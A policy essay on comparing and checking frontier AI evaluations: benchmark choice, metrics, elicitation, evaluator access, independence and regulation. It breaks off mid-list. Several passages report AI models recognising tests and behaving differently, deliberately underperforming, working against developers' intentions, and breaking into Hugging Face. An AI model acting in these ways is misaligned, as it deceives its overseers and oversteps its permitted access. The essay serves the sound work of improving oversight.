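Even with comparable set-ups, results are hard to compare when developers choose different benchmarks. *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) found that 11 major developers mentioned 231 benchmarks when they announced 139 models in 2025. Of these benchmarks, 146 (63.2%) were each used by only one developer, and 89 appeared in the announcement of only one model. Even the most popular, a mathematics competition called AIME 2025, appeared in fewer than half of the announcements.

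Developers also disagreed about what the tests measured. The LiveCodeBench paper describes the benchmark as a test of coding, but only 53.7% of the announcements that used it presented it that way. DeepSeek and Mistral sometimes listed it under reasoning. xAI first listed it under coding and later under "Cost-efficient Intelligence". A buyer comparing two companies' "reasoning" scores could easily be comparing a coding test with a science test.

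Baack and colleagues studied announcements but not system cards, where developers put most of their safety results. None of the 231 benchmarks tested for bias or resistance to attack, but this mainly shows what companies choose to advertise. The study probably understates how hard results are to compare, because it treated most variants of a benchmark as the same one, including variants that counted attempts differently. Two developers could therefore appear to share a benchmark that they had run in incomparable ways.

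The choice of benchmarks can mislead readers even if every score is correct. If a developer runs 40 tests and reports only the ten on which its model beat its rivals, the model will look better than it is. The study can't show how often this happens because the results that companies left out weren't available. But 36 of the benchmarks came wholly or partly from a company that then used them to test its own models, and OpenAI alone created ten.

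Safety benchmarks have a related problem with names. The catalogue by Solanke gives examples of what four familiar metrics can measure:

| Name of the metric | What a higher number can mean |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | A filter classified more prompts correctly; a model answered more factual questions correctly; a model obeyed more explicit rules |
| Safety score | The model leaked forbidden information less often; its answers were safer for particular users; its medical answers were safer |
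| Refusal rate | The model refused more harmful requests; it wrongly refused more harmless ones; it declined more often when it was unsure |
| Attack success rate | More attacks worked; more distinct kinds of attack worked; the successful attacks did more harm |

A high refusal rate is good on some benchmarks and bad on others. Attack success rates are even easier to misread, because a higher rate always sounds worse, even when it was calculated differently. Suppose a red team tries 20 kinds of attack on each of 50 forbidden requests, making 1,000 attempts. If 60 attempts succeed, using 12 kinds of attack between them, the success rate is 6% when counted by attempt and 60% when counted by kind of attack. The 6% figure is more useful for estimating how often a casual user would get through, while the 60% figure matters more to a developer deciding how many weaknesses to fix.

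Scores can also depend on whether a benchmark combines two measures or reports them separately. NESSiE, one of the benchmarks in the catalogue, pairs a task in which the model should withhold information with one in which it should provide it. A model that refuses everything would get a perfect score for safety and zero for helpfulness, so NESSiE also counts the pairs in which the model does both correctly. If a model scores 90% on each task, its joint score could be from 80% to 90%, depending on how many of its mistakes fall on the same pairs.

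Solanke's examples show clashing names across several common metrics, but he did not count how many of the 195 benchmarks have them. This should be one of the easier problems to fix, since a developer can define its metric in a sentence without changing the test.

### Uniform scoring, tailored elicitation

Evaluators should generally score every model in the same way, as the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends.

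The GPQA example shows that using the same scorer for every model can still be unfair if irrelevant details, such as how a model formats its answer, affect the scores. Human checks of the scoring should therefore cover answers from every model in the comparison.

Prompts and tools differ between tests. When OpenAI tested GPT-5 on SWE-bench Verified, it added a short prompt telling the model to check its solutions thoroughly. OpenAI reports that the same prompt did not help o3. Testing both models without the prompt would have understated what GPT-5 could do.

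This matters a great deal for dangerous capabilities. Suppose two models take a hacking test with different prompts, and the capability threshold is a score of 55%.

| | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 45% | 60% |
| Model B | 58% | 50% |

Suppose an evaluator tests two models with the same prompt. With Prompt 1, only Model B crosses the threshold for stronger safeguards, and with Prompt 2, only Model A does. Either way, the test is uniform but misses a dangerous model, because an attacker would try other prompts until one worked. Each model therefore needs its own elicitation, and in this example both should get the stronger safeguards.

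Identical set-ups are still the better choice for some questions. A company that wants to swap one model for another without rewriting its software should test both with its existing prompts. A researcher who wants to know whether a certain prompt helps should change only the prompt.

Evaluators can also combine a common set-up with tailored ones. Epoch AI runs every model in the same simple loop, which includes both a file editor in the style Anthropic uses and a patching tool in the style OpenAI uses. It also publishes separate results for some models in their makers' own coding software, Claude Code and Codex. Readers can compare models on the common set-up and use the separate results to see what some can do with software built for them.

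The weakness of tailored elicitation is that evaluators can put more effort into one model than another. A developer has a strong reason to keep improving its prompts when it wants to lead a coding leaderboard, but less reason when a higher score on a biology test would delay the model's release. It might report that it optimised the prompts for both tests, even if it spent a month on the coding prompts and an afternoon on the biology ones.

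Evaluators could reduce this problem by putting equal effort into each model, even if the prompts differ. They might allow each model the same number of trial prompts, computing budget and hours of expert time. The network already advises evaluators to record which settings they tried and discarded, so a reader could check whether the effort had been similar. Equal effort wouldn't be perfectly fair, because a team that has worked with one company's models for years will find good prompts for them faster. Even a central testing body would have to decide how much extra time to spend on an unfamiliar model.

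## How an outsider can check a reported evaluation

Suppose the developer in the biology example reports that its new model "scored below our threshold". An outsider needs different evidence to check each of the five claims in that sentence: that the developer ran the test as described, that it tested the model it later released, that its staff brought out the model's full ability, that recognising the test did not change the model's behaviour, and that the threshold was suitable.

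| Claim | With the public model and documents | With deeper access to the model | With internal records |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer ran the test as described | Rerun it, if the questions and settings are public | Run it, or a similar test, without the public safeguards | Compare the report with the logs of every run |
| It tested the released model | Notice a large difference in scores | Compare the tested version with the final one | Match the model files and see what changed |
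| Elicitation was sufficient | Show that another method gets a higher score | Get a better estimate of the model's highest score | See what the staff tried and for how long |
| The model did not behave differently | Learn almost nothing | Look for signs in the model's reasoning | Compare tests with ordinary use inside the company |
| The threshold was suitable | Read it and criticise it | Check whether a model just below it could do serious harm | See how the company chose it |

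Deeper access means the developer lets the outsider use versions of the model, or tools for studying it, that customers don't get. Internal records include test logs, training records, decision documents and what staff know.

### Checking the test and the model

If the biology questions are private, the public can check only whether the developer's description of the test is complete. An evaluator with deeper access can rerun the test, but may still need the logs to explain a different result.

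For example, suppose the model has a 50% chance of answering each of the 50 final questions correctly, and the developer runs the test ten times. The scores will average about 50%, but the lowest will typically be around 39%. If the threshold is 50% and the developer publishes only the lowest score, that score is real but misleading. An outsider who reran the test would probably get a higher score, but would need the full logs to tell whether the developer had picked its most favorable run or made an honest mistake.

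Developers sometimes offer a formal statement in place of records. For example, OpenAI gave METR an attestation about GPT-5, stating that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026, *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*). This is useful because contrary results, if they came out later, would show that OpenAI had made a specific false claim, but METR still had to trust that the statement was true.

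The second claim can be false even if everyone is honest, because developers often keep training a model while outsiders test it. Charnock and colleagues warn that a model may change significantly during an evaluation of 20 business days. More time improves the test but also makes the tested version more likely to be outdated. The developer could let the evaluator repeat a few tests on the final version, though a short repeat would miss small changes.

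Internal records can show whether the tested and released versions of a model are identical. Each model file has a digital fingerprint, a short code that almost certainly changes if any number in the file does. If the fingerprints match, the developer tested the same model it released. If they don't, someone still has to work out whether the change affected the dangerous ability being evaluated.

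*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) suggests that every audit conclusion should list the conditions under which it holds and lapse automatically when any of them stops being true. A result from a biology evaluation might lapse when the developer trains the model further or gives it new tools. This would stop a company from citing an old check for a model that has since changed.

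### Checking elicitation and behaviour

Outside tests can show that a developer's elicitation was too weak much more easily than that it was sufficient. If the developer reports a score of 30% and an outsider gets 60% with better prompts, the developer missed something. If the outsider also gets 30%, the model may have reached its limit, or both teams may have missed the same method.

The public version of a model is poorly suited to checking a reported evaluation because its safeguards may block the questions and its usage limits may prevent the evaluator from making enough attempts to get a precise score. Developers can instead provide a version without refusal training. They can also let evaluators fine-tune the model, which means training it a little further on examples of the task. This may get the model to use relevant knowledge that it has but rarely uses.

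It also helps an evaluator to see the probabilities the model assigns to each possible next word or piece of a word. Suppose a model gives a dangerous one-word answer 1% of the time. An evaluator who sees only the model's answers needs about 300 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing the dangerous one at least once, while one who sees the probabilities could read off the 1% after a single attempt. This works less well for a page of laboratory instructions, because a correct page can be worded in many ways.

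Outsiders will find it even harder to check whether a model behaved differently because it recognised a test. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* notes that Apollo and OpenAI have found that models may do this. The public sees only the resulting behaviour, which might look good.

Evaluators who can read a model's written reasoning can sometimes tell a refusal from a lack of ability. They may also be able to detect deliberate underperformance if they can see the numbers inside the model as it works. Charnock and colleagues report that such methods have worked on models anyone can download, but that as of January 2026 outside evaluators had not yet tested the leading companies' closed models with full internal access.

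Records of ordinary use are valuable here because they show how the model behaves outside a staged test, but they can't cover every situation the public model will be used in. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies loss of control, told NPR that it is "very difficult" to make sure results are informative beyond the specific settings of a test. UK AISI also considers the science too immature for an independent evaluation to certify that a system is safe. A careful outsider can therefore find good reasons to doubt the third and fourth claims but can't fully confirm either.

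### Three levels of access

"External testing" can mean anything from a few days with a chatbot to months inside the company. Charnock and colleagues propose three access levels, AL1 to AL3, to make the differences clear. Each level specifies what the evaluator can do with the model, what the developer discloses and how long the evaluation lasts.

| | AL1 | AL2 | AL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of the model | Ask questions; read answers and reasoning; use earlier versions and ones without refusal training; switch filters on and off | Everything in AL1, plus fine-tuning, word probabilities and the filters' responses | Everything in AL2, plus inspecting and altering the numbers inside the model as it works |
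| Information | Standing instructions, tools, outline of training data, details of safeguards, statements about internal tests | Everything in AL1, plus detailed test methods and the settings used in the product | Everything in AL2, plus full test reports and transcripts and a detailed breakdown of the training data |
| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
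| Suggested use | Minor updates and low-risk models | Models with significantly greater abilities | Very large jumps in ability, or releases that depend on the result |

The levels are meant to clarify the EU Code of Practice, which asks signatories to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access. The code mentions "best practice", "the state of the art" and "more innovative" methods, and Charnock and colleagues match these phrases to AL1, AL2 and AL3. They acknowledge that they had only public information about the access companies give. The code is also open to interpretation, as they acknowledge, and the European Commission could reasonably read it differently.

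Many real evaluations would fall short even of AL1, which requires at least 20 business days. External evaluators had one week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and SecureBio had four days with GPT-6 Astra. Charnock and colleagues also describe AL1 inconsistently. They write that it leaves too little time to design new tests or repeat old ones, but they consider both possible at AL2, which has the same minimum.

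They think AL2 is clearly feasible for developers, since companies have already offered many parts of it. For example, OpenAI has let users fine-tune models and see word probabilities, and OpenAI and Anthropic have given the British and American institutes details of their safeguards.

Greater access also brings risks for the developer. Someone who can see the probabilities a model assigns to each word may be able to work out the model's size and parts of its design. An evaluator who works for several companies could accidentally carry knowledge from one to another. Developers can reduce these risks by keeping the model on their own computers, providing temporary accounts and showing the most sensitive documents only on site.

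Evaluators need some privacy too. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne argue in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) that without it, people can't fully trust an evaluator's independence or results. For instance, if SecureBio ran secret virology questions on a developer's computers and the developer kept the text, the next model could learn the answers in training. Protecting one side's privacy can reduce the other's, because keeping the model on the developer's computers protects the model but exposes the evaluator's questions.

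The three levels help most with the first, third and fourth claims. The full transcripts in AL3, for example, would expose a developer that published only its lowest score. But none of the levels includes proof that the tested model is the one the developer released, or shows whether the threshold was suitable.

### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose a separate scale for how confident a reader can be in an auditor's conclusions. Their AI Assurance Levels run from AAL-1 to AAL-4 and apply to audits of a company's safety and security practices, including its computing hardware and how it makes decisions.

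Brundage and colleagues describe AAL-1 as the peak of current practice. At this level, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. At AAL-2, auditors use more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and look more broadly at the organisation. At AAL-3 they would take even less for granted, and at AAL-4 they could rule out significant deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a baseline for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. They consider AAL-3 and AAL-4 infeasible for now.

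AL3 and AAL-3 sound alike, but one scale can't be converted into the other because AL3 measures access and AAL-3 measures assurance. An evaluator with AL3 access to a model file that the company had specially prepared could learn a great deal about that file, but could offer little assurance about the public model without evidence that the two matched. An auditor with no access to the inside of the model could still confirm, with strong evidence, that a safety committee had approved its release.

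Ruling out deception is especially difficult because the company normally controls the computers, the logs and access to its staff. If it removed a damaging test from the logs before an auditor arrived, the remaining records could look complete. An auditor might discover the gap by comparing test records with computing bills or by interviewing staff privately, but a determined company could try to hide that evidence too.

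Several of the paper's many co-authors work for METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and other organisations that would benefit from more demand for audits. That is a reason to examine their case for auditing carefully, but it doesn't weaken the distinction between access and assurance.

### AEF-1 and the terms evaluators get

AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's voluntary standard, requires "sufficient technical access to assess the specific system characteristics being evaluated", as Charnock and colleagues quote it. It also recommends that evaluators receive, where relevant:

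- the model's standing instructions
- information about its training and training data
- the developer's existing test results
- known vulnerabilities
- the ability to fine-tune the model, if users will be able to do so.

AEF-1 is also the source of the 20-day guideline that SecureBio cited regarding Astra. Shared terms could spare evaluators from negotiating each contract from scratch. But the word "sufficient" is open to dispute because a developer might consider chatbot access sufficient for a test that an evaluator thinks requires fine-tuning.

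Staff from METR, Transluce and Epoch AI helped write AEF-1, so it has support among evaluators. No frontier developer appears to have publicly adopted it. Developers have instead agreed on separate terms with each evaluator, and those terms vary a lot.

Anthropic has gone furthest with METR. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that METR had started receiving employee-like access and would publish the results of its risk assessments. A month later, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and the interpretability company Goodfire, according to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). The METR and Apollo arrangements each involve a team of six.

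| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Risks, incidents and company practices | Four claims about whether models work against their developers' intentions |
| Access | Roughly that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams | Relevant code, data, training results and model versions, for agreed models and periods |
| Limits | No customer data, legally privileged information or, normally, model architecture | OpenAI can withhold information for technical, security or intellectual property reasons |
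| Conversations with staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information | Mainly with employees OpenAI has approved; Apollo can suggest others |
| Publication | Anthropic has no veto but can require narrow redactions | Apollo reaches its own conclusions; OpenAI can request redactions, though not just because a finding is unfavourable |

Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* and Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* describe Anthropic's terms for METR. METR can publicly dispute a redaction without revealing the missing text, and Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions. A reader who sees only a favourable summary can't otherwise tell whether the company removed unfavourable evidence.

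Anthropic gives outside evaluators different terms depending on which of three tiers they are in, according to Reuters. Evaluators in the lowest tier conduct narrow investigations and need approval to publish. SecureBio is in this tier while it reviews the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August Risk Report. Evaluators in the middle tier get more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions. METR's tier, the highest, adds employee-like access. A reader needs to know which tier a finding came from, because the statement "Anthropic works with outside evaluators" is true of all three.

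At OpenAI, the main dispute is over conversations with staff. Apollo can't publish something it learned only from an employee unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so. This rule protects readers from office rumours, but it also gives the company some control over evidence that could embarrass it.

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objected that the assessors' access was narrow and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. She said interviews with employees help evaluators find their blind spots, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replied that embedded evaluations have no standards yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. It added that assessors can ask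 to speak to employees who are not yet on the approved list.

Employees also need to feel safe answering evaluators' questions. OpenAI dismissed three people in the autumn for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. CNBC reports that two of them said publicly that they believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes their account. Whoever is right, colleagues who believe the two researchers may say less to evaluators, and access to test logs would not make up for that.

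### Independence: METR and Accenture

Evaluators with good access may still be reluctant to publish bad news. METR has tried to avoid the most obvious conflict of interest by refusing money from AI companies and their executives, according to AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. It also took no payment from OpenAI for investigating how the company's models broke into Hugging Face. CNBC reports that METR raised commitments of about $71 million in six months of 2026, compared with contributions of $13.6 million in all of 2024. With that funding, METR could probably stay open if it lost access to a developer.

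Critics are more concerned about personal ties. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, has questioned METR's independence because of its links to Anthropic's investors and staff. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that an Anthropic employee recently moved to METR, and that a lead outside investigator of the Hugging Face incident is married to Paul Christiano, who joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. A METR spokesperson replied that Christiano joined the board after the investigation ended.

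That reply deals with the timing of the investigation. METR is now assessing OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, so a disclosed tie of this kind is also relevant to its current work. METR could manage the tie by assigning other staff. AI companies and safety officials point out that the research community is small and that developers' former employees are well qualified to test models. Brundage and colleagues recommend waiting periods for people who move between developers and auditors in either direction. Long waiting periods would strengthen independence but could exclude some of the few people able to do the work.

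Clubic reports that METR also prevents its researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects from seeing the embedded team's work. This limits the spread of confidential information, but it doesn't by itself stop friendships or future job offers from influencing someone's judgement.

Accenture has a commercial conflict of interest in evaluating Anthropic's models, because Anthropic is paying it directly for its contribution. Anthropic announced in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (September 2026) that Faculty, Accenture's AI business, would test Anthropic's models and safeguards and assess whether the models act as intended. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years.

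Anthropic and Accenture already had a large commercial partnership. Anthropic (2025) announced an Accenture Anthropic Business Group and plans to train about 30,000 Accenture staff on Claude. In March 2026 Accenture launched a security product powered by Claude, and it expected its work with AI partners, including Anthropic, to more than double within a year, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic To Embed Accenture Evaluators To Test AI Safety*. A finding that Claude was unsafe could therefore hurt products and services that Accenture sells.

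More than 100 AI researchers signed a public letter on the day of the September announcement. The letter, as quoted by AFP, states that embedded evaluators "should not have other significant commercial business" with frontier AI companies. Accenture's arrangement appears to fail that condition. In October, Anthropic published criteria under which evaluators should not hold equity in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture might meet these because it is a huge consulting firm with many other clients. The letter's condition is better here because a firm that doesn't depend on a client can still very much want to keep it.

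Koivula and Tlaie cite the best-known precedent, Arthur Andersen, which earned millions in consulting fees from Enron while also auditing its accounts, and ignored signs of fraud. The comparison shows how the incentive can work, but there is no evidence that Faculty has softened a finding about Claude.

Anthropic has responded to concerns about payment and the choice of evaluator, but not about Accenture's consulting business. It defended paying Accenture directly on the grounds that the work was important and urgent, and said the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* adds that the deal is not exclusive, so other organisations can check the same models and Accenture can work for other developers. Faculty could reduce the concern about consulting by publishing its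 methods, its full findings and the value of Accenture's other contracts with Anthropic. However, Anthropic said in October that its partnerships other than the one with METR were at an early stage, with more limited access and publication rights.

Goodfire's work at OpenAI is less of a public check because it is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use Goodfire's analysis of models' inner workings to make improvements. Goodfire will also publish some findings. The work may make OpenAI's models safer, but it is closer to technical help than to an audit.

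### Whether outside evaluation is compulsory

No general legal duty yet requires every frontier developer to have an outsider test its models before release. The main rules and promises differ in how close they come:

- **The EU AI Act** requires developers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them, but Article 55 does not specify that an outsider must do it.
- **The EU Code of Practice** requires signatories to use independent outside evaluators, with exceptions, but signing is voluntary.
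- **California's SB 53** lets the state enforce a company's promise of an outside test, but the company decides whether to make it.
- **Illinois** has legislated for safety audits. An audit of whether a company followed its policy need not include a new test of its model.
- **The White House accord** commits six companies to working with external auditors or evaluators, but is not legally binding.

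California's new registry of evaluators makes it easier to require outside checks later, but setting it up is a separate step from requiring them.

The EU code has the most detailed terms on access. Charnock and colleagues cite its guidance that at least 20 business days is appropriate for most systemic risks and evaluation methods. Where relevant, evaluation teams should also receive training data, past results and the model's standing instructions. After release, signatories must give outside evaluators access to the model versions with the fewest safeguards and to the reasoning those versions write out. An evaluator who found a hidden ability at that point could help the developer correct its mistake, but customers might already have found the ability.

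Courts are another possible route to internal records, because lawsuits often let the other side demand documents that a company would not give an evaluator. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI in November, and that the state's attorney general cited 80 incidents that he said showed a loss of control. Lawsuits are slow, however, and usually begin after something has gone wrong.

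### Who decides whether the threshold is suitable

Suppose two developers use the same biology test and both of their models score 45%. The first developer requires extra safeguards at 50% and the second at 30%. An auditor with complete logs could truthfully report that the first model is below its developer's threshold and the second is above. The first developer could then advertise an independently verified result while releasing its model with weaker safeguards than the second developer's equally capable model.

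Fragmented standards limit outside checking because an auditor who works to a developer's own standard can confirm that the company followed it, but not that the standard was adequate. Better access would make the 45% figure more reliable in both cases, but wouldn't help anyone choose between 30% and 50%. *Toward Consistent Auditing of AI* makes the related point that audits are hard to compare because developers view risks differently and don't share measures of them.

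Brundage and colleagues want auditors to verify a company's claims and to judge its systems and practices against its own policies, the relevant regulations and the industry's best practices. Auditors can verify claims even when standards are fragmented. Judging is harder for a biology threshold, because the EU code doesn't set a number and the industry hasn't agreed on one. The auditor then has to rely mainly on the company's policy.

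Even checking consistency can be difficult when that policy is vague. Anthropic's CB-2 threshold, for example, depends on whether a model replaces a specialist. Two honest auditors with the same records could disagree about this, because each would have to fill in part of the standard with their own judgment.

A virologist doesn't need an official standard to recognise that a threshold is dangerously high. METR can publish its own view of the risks at Anthropic, and Brundage and colleagues think auditors should be able to choose their own measures and criteria. An expert who reports that a company followed its policy but that the policy is too weak tells the public much more than one who only confirms the score.

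But that judgement depends on the expert's reputation, and the company can reject it. Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but admits the comparison is imperfect. Bank examiners work for a regulator that can order a bank to change its behaviour, whereas METR can publish its disagreement but can't delay a release. And if each developer had a different evaluator with its own criteria, readers would have to compare the evaluators' standards as well as the companies'.

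Auditors could make their reports more useful by judging separately whether a score is accurate and whether the developer's threshold is appropriate. If a developer requires safeguards at 50% and reports a score of 45%, the auditor might confirm the score from the logs and then explain why it would have required safeguards at 30%. Readers could see which part rests on records and which on expert judgement, and the developer would have to defend its threshold without citing the verified score.

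## Ways to bring the standards together

Proposals for bringing evaluation standards together range from a shared reporting template to a law that would let a government block a release. The weaker proposals need few resources and can start immediately, but only the stronger ones would affect the thresholds each developer sets for how much danger is acceptable.

| Approach | Layers it could join | Progress by December 2026 |
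|---|---|---|
| Common reporting formats | What to report | Several published, all voluntary |
| Joint tests by public institutes | How to run the test | Three exercises in 2024 and 2025 |
| Testing once and sharing results | How to run the test; who checks | An agreement in 2025, with little visible sharing since |
| A central testing body | What to test; how to run it; what to report; who checks | An idea, with small-scale relatives |
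| Licensed auditors | Who checks; whether a threshold is adequate | A bill in the US Congress |
| Mandatory government evaluation | All five, in principle | Several US proposals, none of them law |

### Common reporting formats

Under the least demanding approach, developers choose their own tests but describe them in a common format. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga et al., 2025) sets out such a format for benchmark tests of chemical and biological abilities, developed in consultation with 23 experts from government, academia, civil society and AI companies.

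STREAM has 28 criteria in six groups. The groups cover the threat the test addresses, the questions and grading, elicitation, the model's results, a comparison such as human experts' scores, and the developer's conclusions. Some criteria are alternatives, with one set for human graders and another for automatic ones, so no test has to meet all 28. A report gets partial credit on a criterion for giving the minimum details and full credit for also giving most or all of the rest.

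Under STREAM, the developer in the biology example would report how many questions it scored (50), how many times it ran the test, which safeguards were on and how well human experts did. It would also include a sample question and state what result would have changed its conclusion. If a detail could help someone build a weapon, the developer could show it to an independent body, such as UK AISI, and publish that body's statement instead.

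In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) applied the format to three reports from spring 2025, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. At least one report partly or fully met 16 of 23 criteria, but none met nearly that many for any single test. For its best-described test, the o3 report at least partly met 11 of the 20 applicable criteria. The Opus 4 report met at most 11 of 23 for any test, and the Gemini report at most 5 of 19.

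One of their examples shows how much a missing detail can matter. OpenAI ran a version of SecureBio's virology test in which the model picks a single answer, and o3 and the older o1 both scored 59%. SecureBio later ran the harder version, in which the model must find every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% to o1's 35%. Someone who read only OpenAI's report would have thought that o3 was no better than its predecessor at fixing laboratory problems. SecureBio had not yet published its recommended method, and OpenAI did name the version it used, but OpenAI didn't warn readers that the easier version might hide a difference.

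None of the three reports met the other seven criteria. They gave no sample questions, no full account of elicitation and no concrete description of the evidence that would have led to a different conclusion. The last gap remained in November 2026, when thezvi complained that nobody outside Anthropic knew what result would have put Mythos 5.2 over the threshold.

Three reports are a small sample, and all of them came out before STREAM existed. The three scorers had also helped write STREAM, though they sent their scores to the companies and considered any objections.

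*Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) asks auditors to report six things about the circumstances of a test: who they are, what they evaluated, how they did it, what access and resources they had, how the developer chose and paid them, and who reviewed the work. It also asks them to justify their choices throughout and state their assumptions and limits. A card for SecureBio's work on GPT-6 Astra would list the four days of access next to the results, where readers would easily notice them.

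Staufer and colleagues scored 20 evaluation reports from 2023 to 2025, rating each feature from 0 (nothing) to 2 (comprehensive). Reports averaged 1.25 on what the evaluators tested, but only 0.35 on the evaluators' access and resources and 0.15 on how developers chose and paid them. No report stated which changes to the model would make its findings out of date. Official guidance did little to help, since only two of 21 laws, norms and company policies called for information about auditors' access.

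The main objection to both formats is that a bad test can be well reported. STREAM grades only the reporting, and Staufer and colleagues would give full marks for review to an auditor who admitted that nobody had reviewed the work and explained why. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, a government department, also warns in *What information should AI evaluators share?* that overly rigid reporting rules could encourage gaming. Still, readers can't spot a bad test without a description of it. If they can see that a developer tried one prompt for an afternoon, for example, they can at least object.

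Filling in forms also takes time, which evaluators with four days don't have. But evaluators already have most of the information an Audit Card requires. Reuel and colleagues fill in Evaluation Cards from published results, which means no extra work for evaluators, although these cards can't include details that nobody wrote down.

### Joint tests by public institutes

Public institutes have also tried running the same tests together. The international network held three such exercises, in November 2024, February 2025 and mid-2025.

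American, British and Singaporean experts led the first exercise, which tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on academic knowledge, on several languages, and on whether it invented facts that were not in a document it had to use. The second covered ten languages, including Cantonese and Kiswahili. The institutes translated about 6,000 prompts on five kinds of harm, including violent crime and breaches of privacy, and gave them to two openly available models. Another AI model and human reviewers judged the answers, and the two sometimes disagreed. The strength of the safeguards varied with the language and the type of harm. The institutes concluded that evaluators need translations that fit the local culture and clearer instructions for human reviewers.

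In the third exercise, the institutes tested AI agents. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led the work on hacking. The institutes focused more on how to test agents properly than on how well the models did.

Joint tests help settle how a test should be run because they show which choices affect the result. Suppose two institutes give the same model the same 50 biology questions and get scores of 40% and 52%. Chance could easily explain the gap. If they got the same scores on 1,000 questions, chance would be a very unlikely explanation, and they would have to check whether the translation, the grader or the computers running the model caused the difference. An institute testing alone would see only one score and have no reason to check.

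No release depended on these exercises, and none of them set a threshold. Each took months to organise, which is reasonable for a practice run, but developers now release models every few weeks, so joint testing in this form can't serve as a routine check before release. Its value is in making the institutes' separate tests more alike, and the network's July 2026 guidance continues that work.

### Testing once and sharing results

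If institutes trust one another's methods, a developer could have a model tested once and send the result to all of them. Scale AI announced a scheme of this kind with the US institute, now called CAISI, in February 2025. The two would design tests together, and Scale would run them. Developers of any size could then choose to share their results with the network's institutes.

Institutes could save a lot of time by relying on one full test. If five institutes each spend 20 business days testing a model, they use 100 team-days in total. If one runs the full test and the other four each spend three days checking its records and trying different tests, the total falls to 32.

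Little sharing has been visible since. Scale promised more details within weeks, but neither it nor the institutes seem to have announced a case where several governments relied on the same result. According to FedScoop, the partnership's first benchmark was DualChem. It gives models a common test but doesn't provide a way for governments to accept one another's findings.

Optional sharing is a serious weakness, because a developer can look at its score first, then send good results to ten governments and keep bad ones to itself. Registering each test in advance would fix this, because the institutes would notice a missing result. The tester's independence also matters more when everyone relies on it, and Meta bought 49% of Scale, the tester, a few months after the agreement.

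Sharing one full test also spreads any flaw in it, so the short checks should differ from it. Each government would still have to decide how to respond to a given score, such as 45%.

### A central testing body

Euro NCAP, a European programme that has crash-tested new cars since 1997, is a popular model for bringing AI evaluation standards closer together. Carmakers take part voluntarily because a good safety rating helps sell cars. Some complained at first that the tests were too harsh for anyone to earn top marks, but Volvo did so within months. The programme has made its tests harder several times, and it warns buyers not to compare ratings from different periods.

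A shared testing body for AI would receive each developer's nearly finished model before launch, run the same tests on all of them and publish the scores. It could test each model with common software and again with the developer's own, as Epoch AI does for some models. Developers could also give it their private tests to run on rivals' models, without the rivals seeing the questions. Companies, governments and donors could fund it, with no company holding a seat on its board.

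This would join four of the five layers. It could also join the fifth if the body published a rating with fixed cut-offs. However, a developer with a very poor rating could still release its model.

Parts of the idea already exist in Epoch AI's independent runs and NIST's new testing programme, but neither supplies most of the safety results in system cards.

The comparison with cars is weakest on incentives. A driver who buys a safer car is less likely to die in it, but a customer who buys a model that can't help a terrorist gets no more protection than anyone else. Some customers would prefer the model that refuses less. Ratings might therefore work well for reliability and privacy, which buyers care about, and poorly for the risk of biological weapons. Governments and large companies could create the missing incentive by buying only from developers that take part.

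Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to recognise emissions tests and pollute less during them. AI models can recognise tests without anyone programming them to, so a central body would need to vary its tests and also look at behaviour in ordinary use.

### Licensed auditors

Governments could also leave testing to private organisations and control who may do it. On 4 June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act, under which CAISI would license and oversee organisations that audit frontier developers. Transformer notes that developers would have to hire a licensed auditor but would not have to follow its recommendations.

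The sponsors then split the draft into separate bills, as Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reports. The auditing rules went into the FRONTIER Act, which they introduced on 23 July. Amuse on X's *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, a critical commentary, describes two levels of checking in that bill:

- Large developers must publish a framework and have an independent auditor check every year that they follow it.
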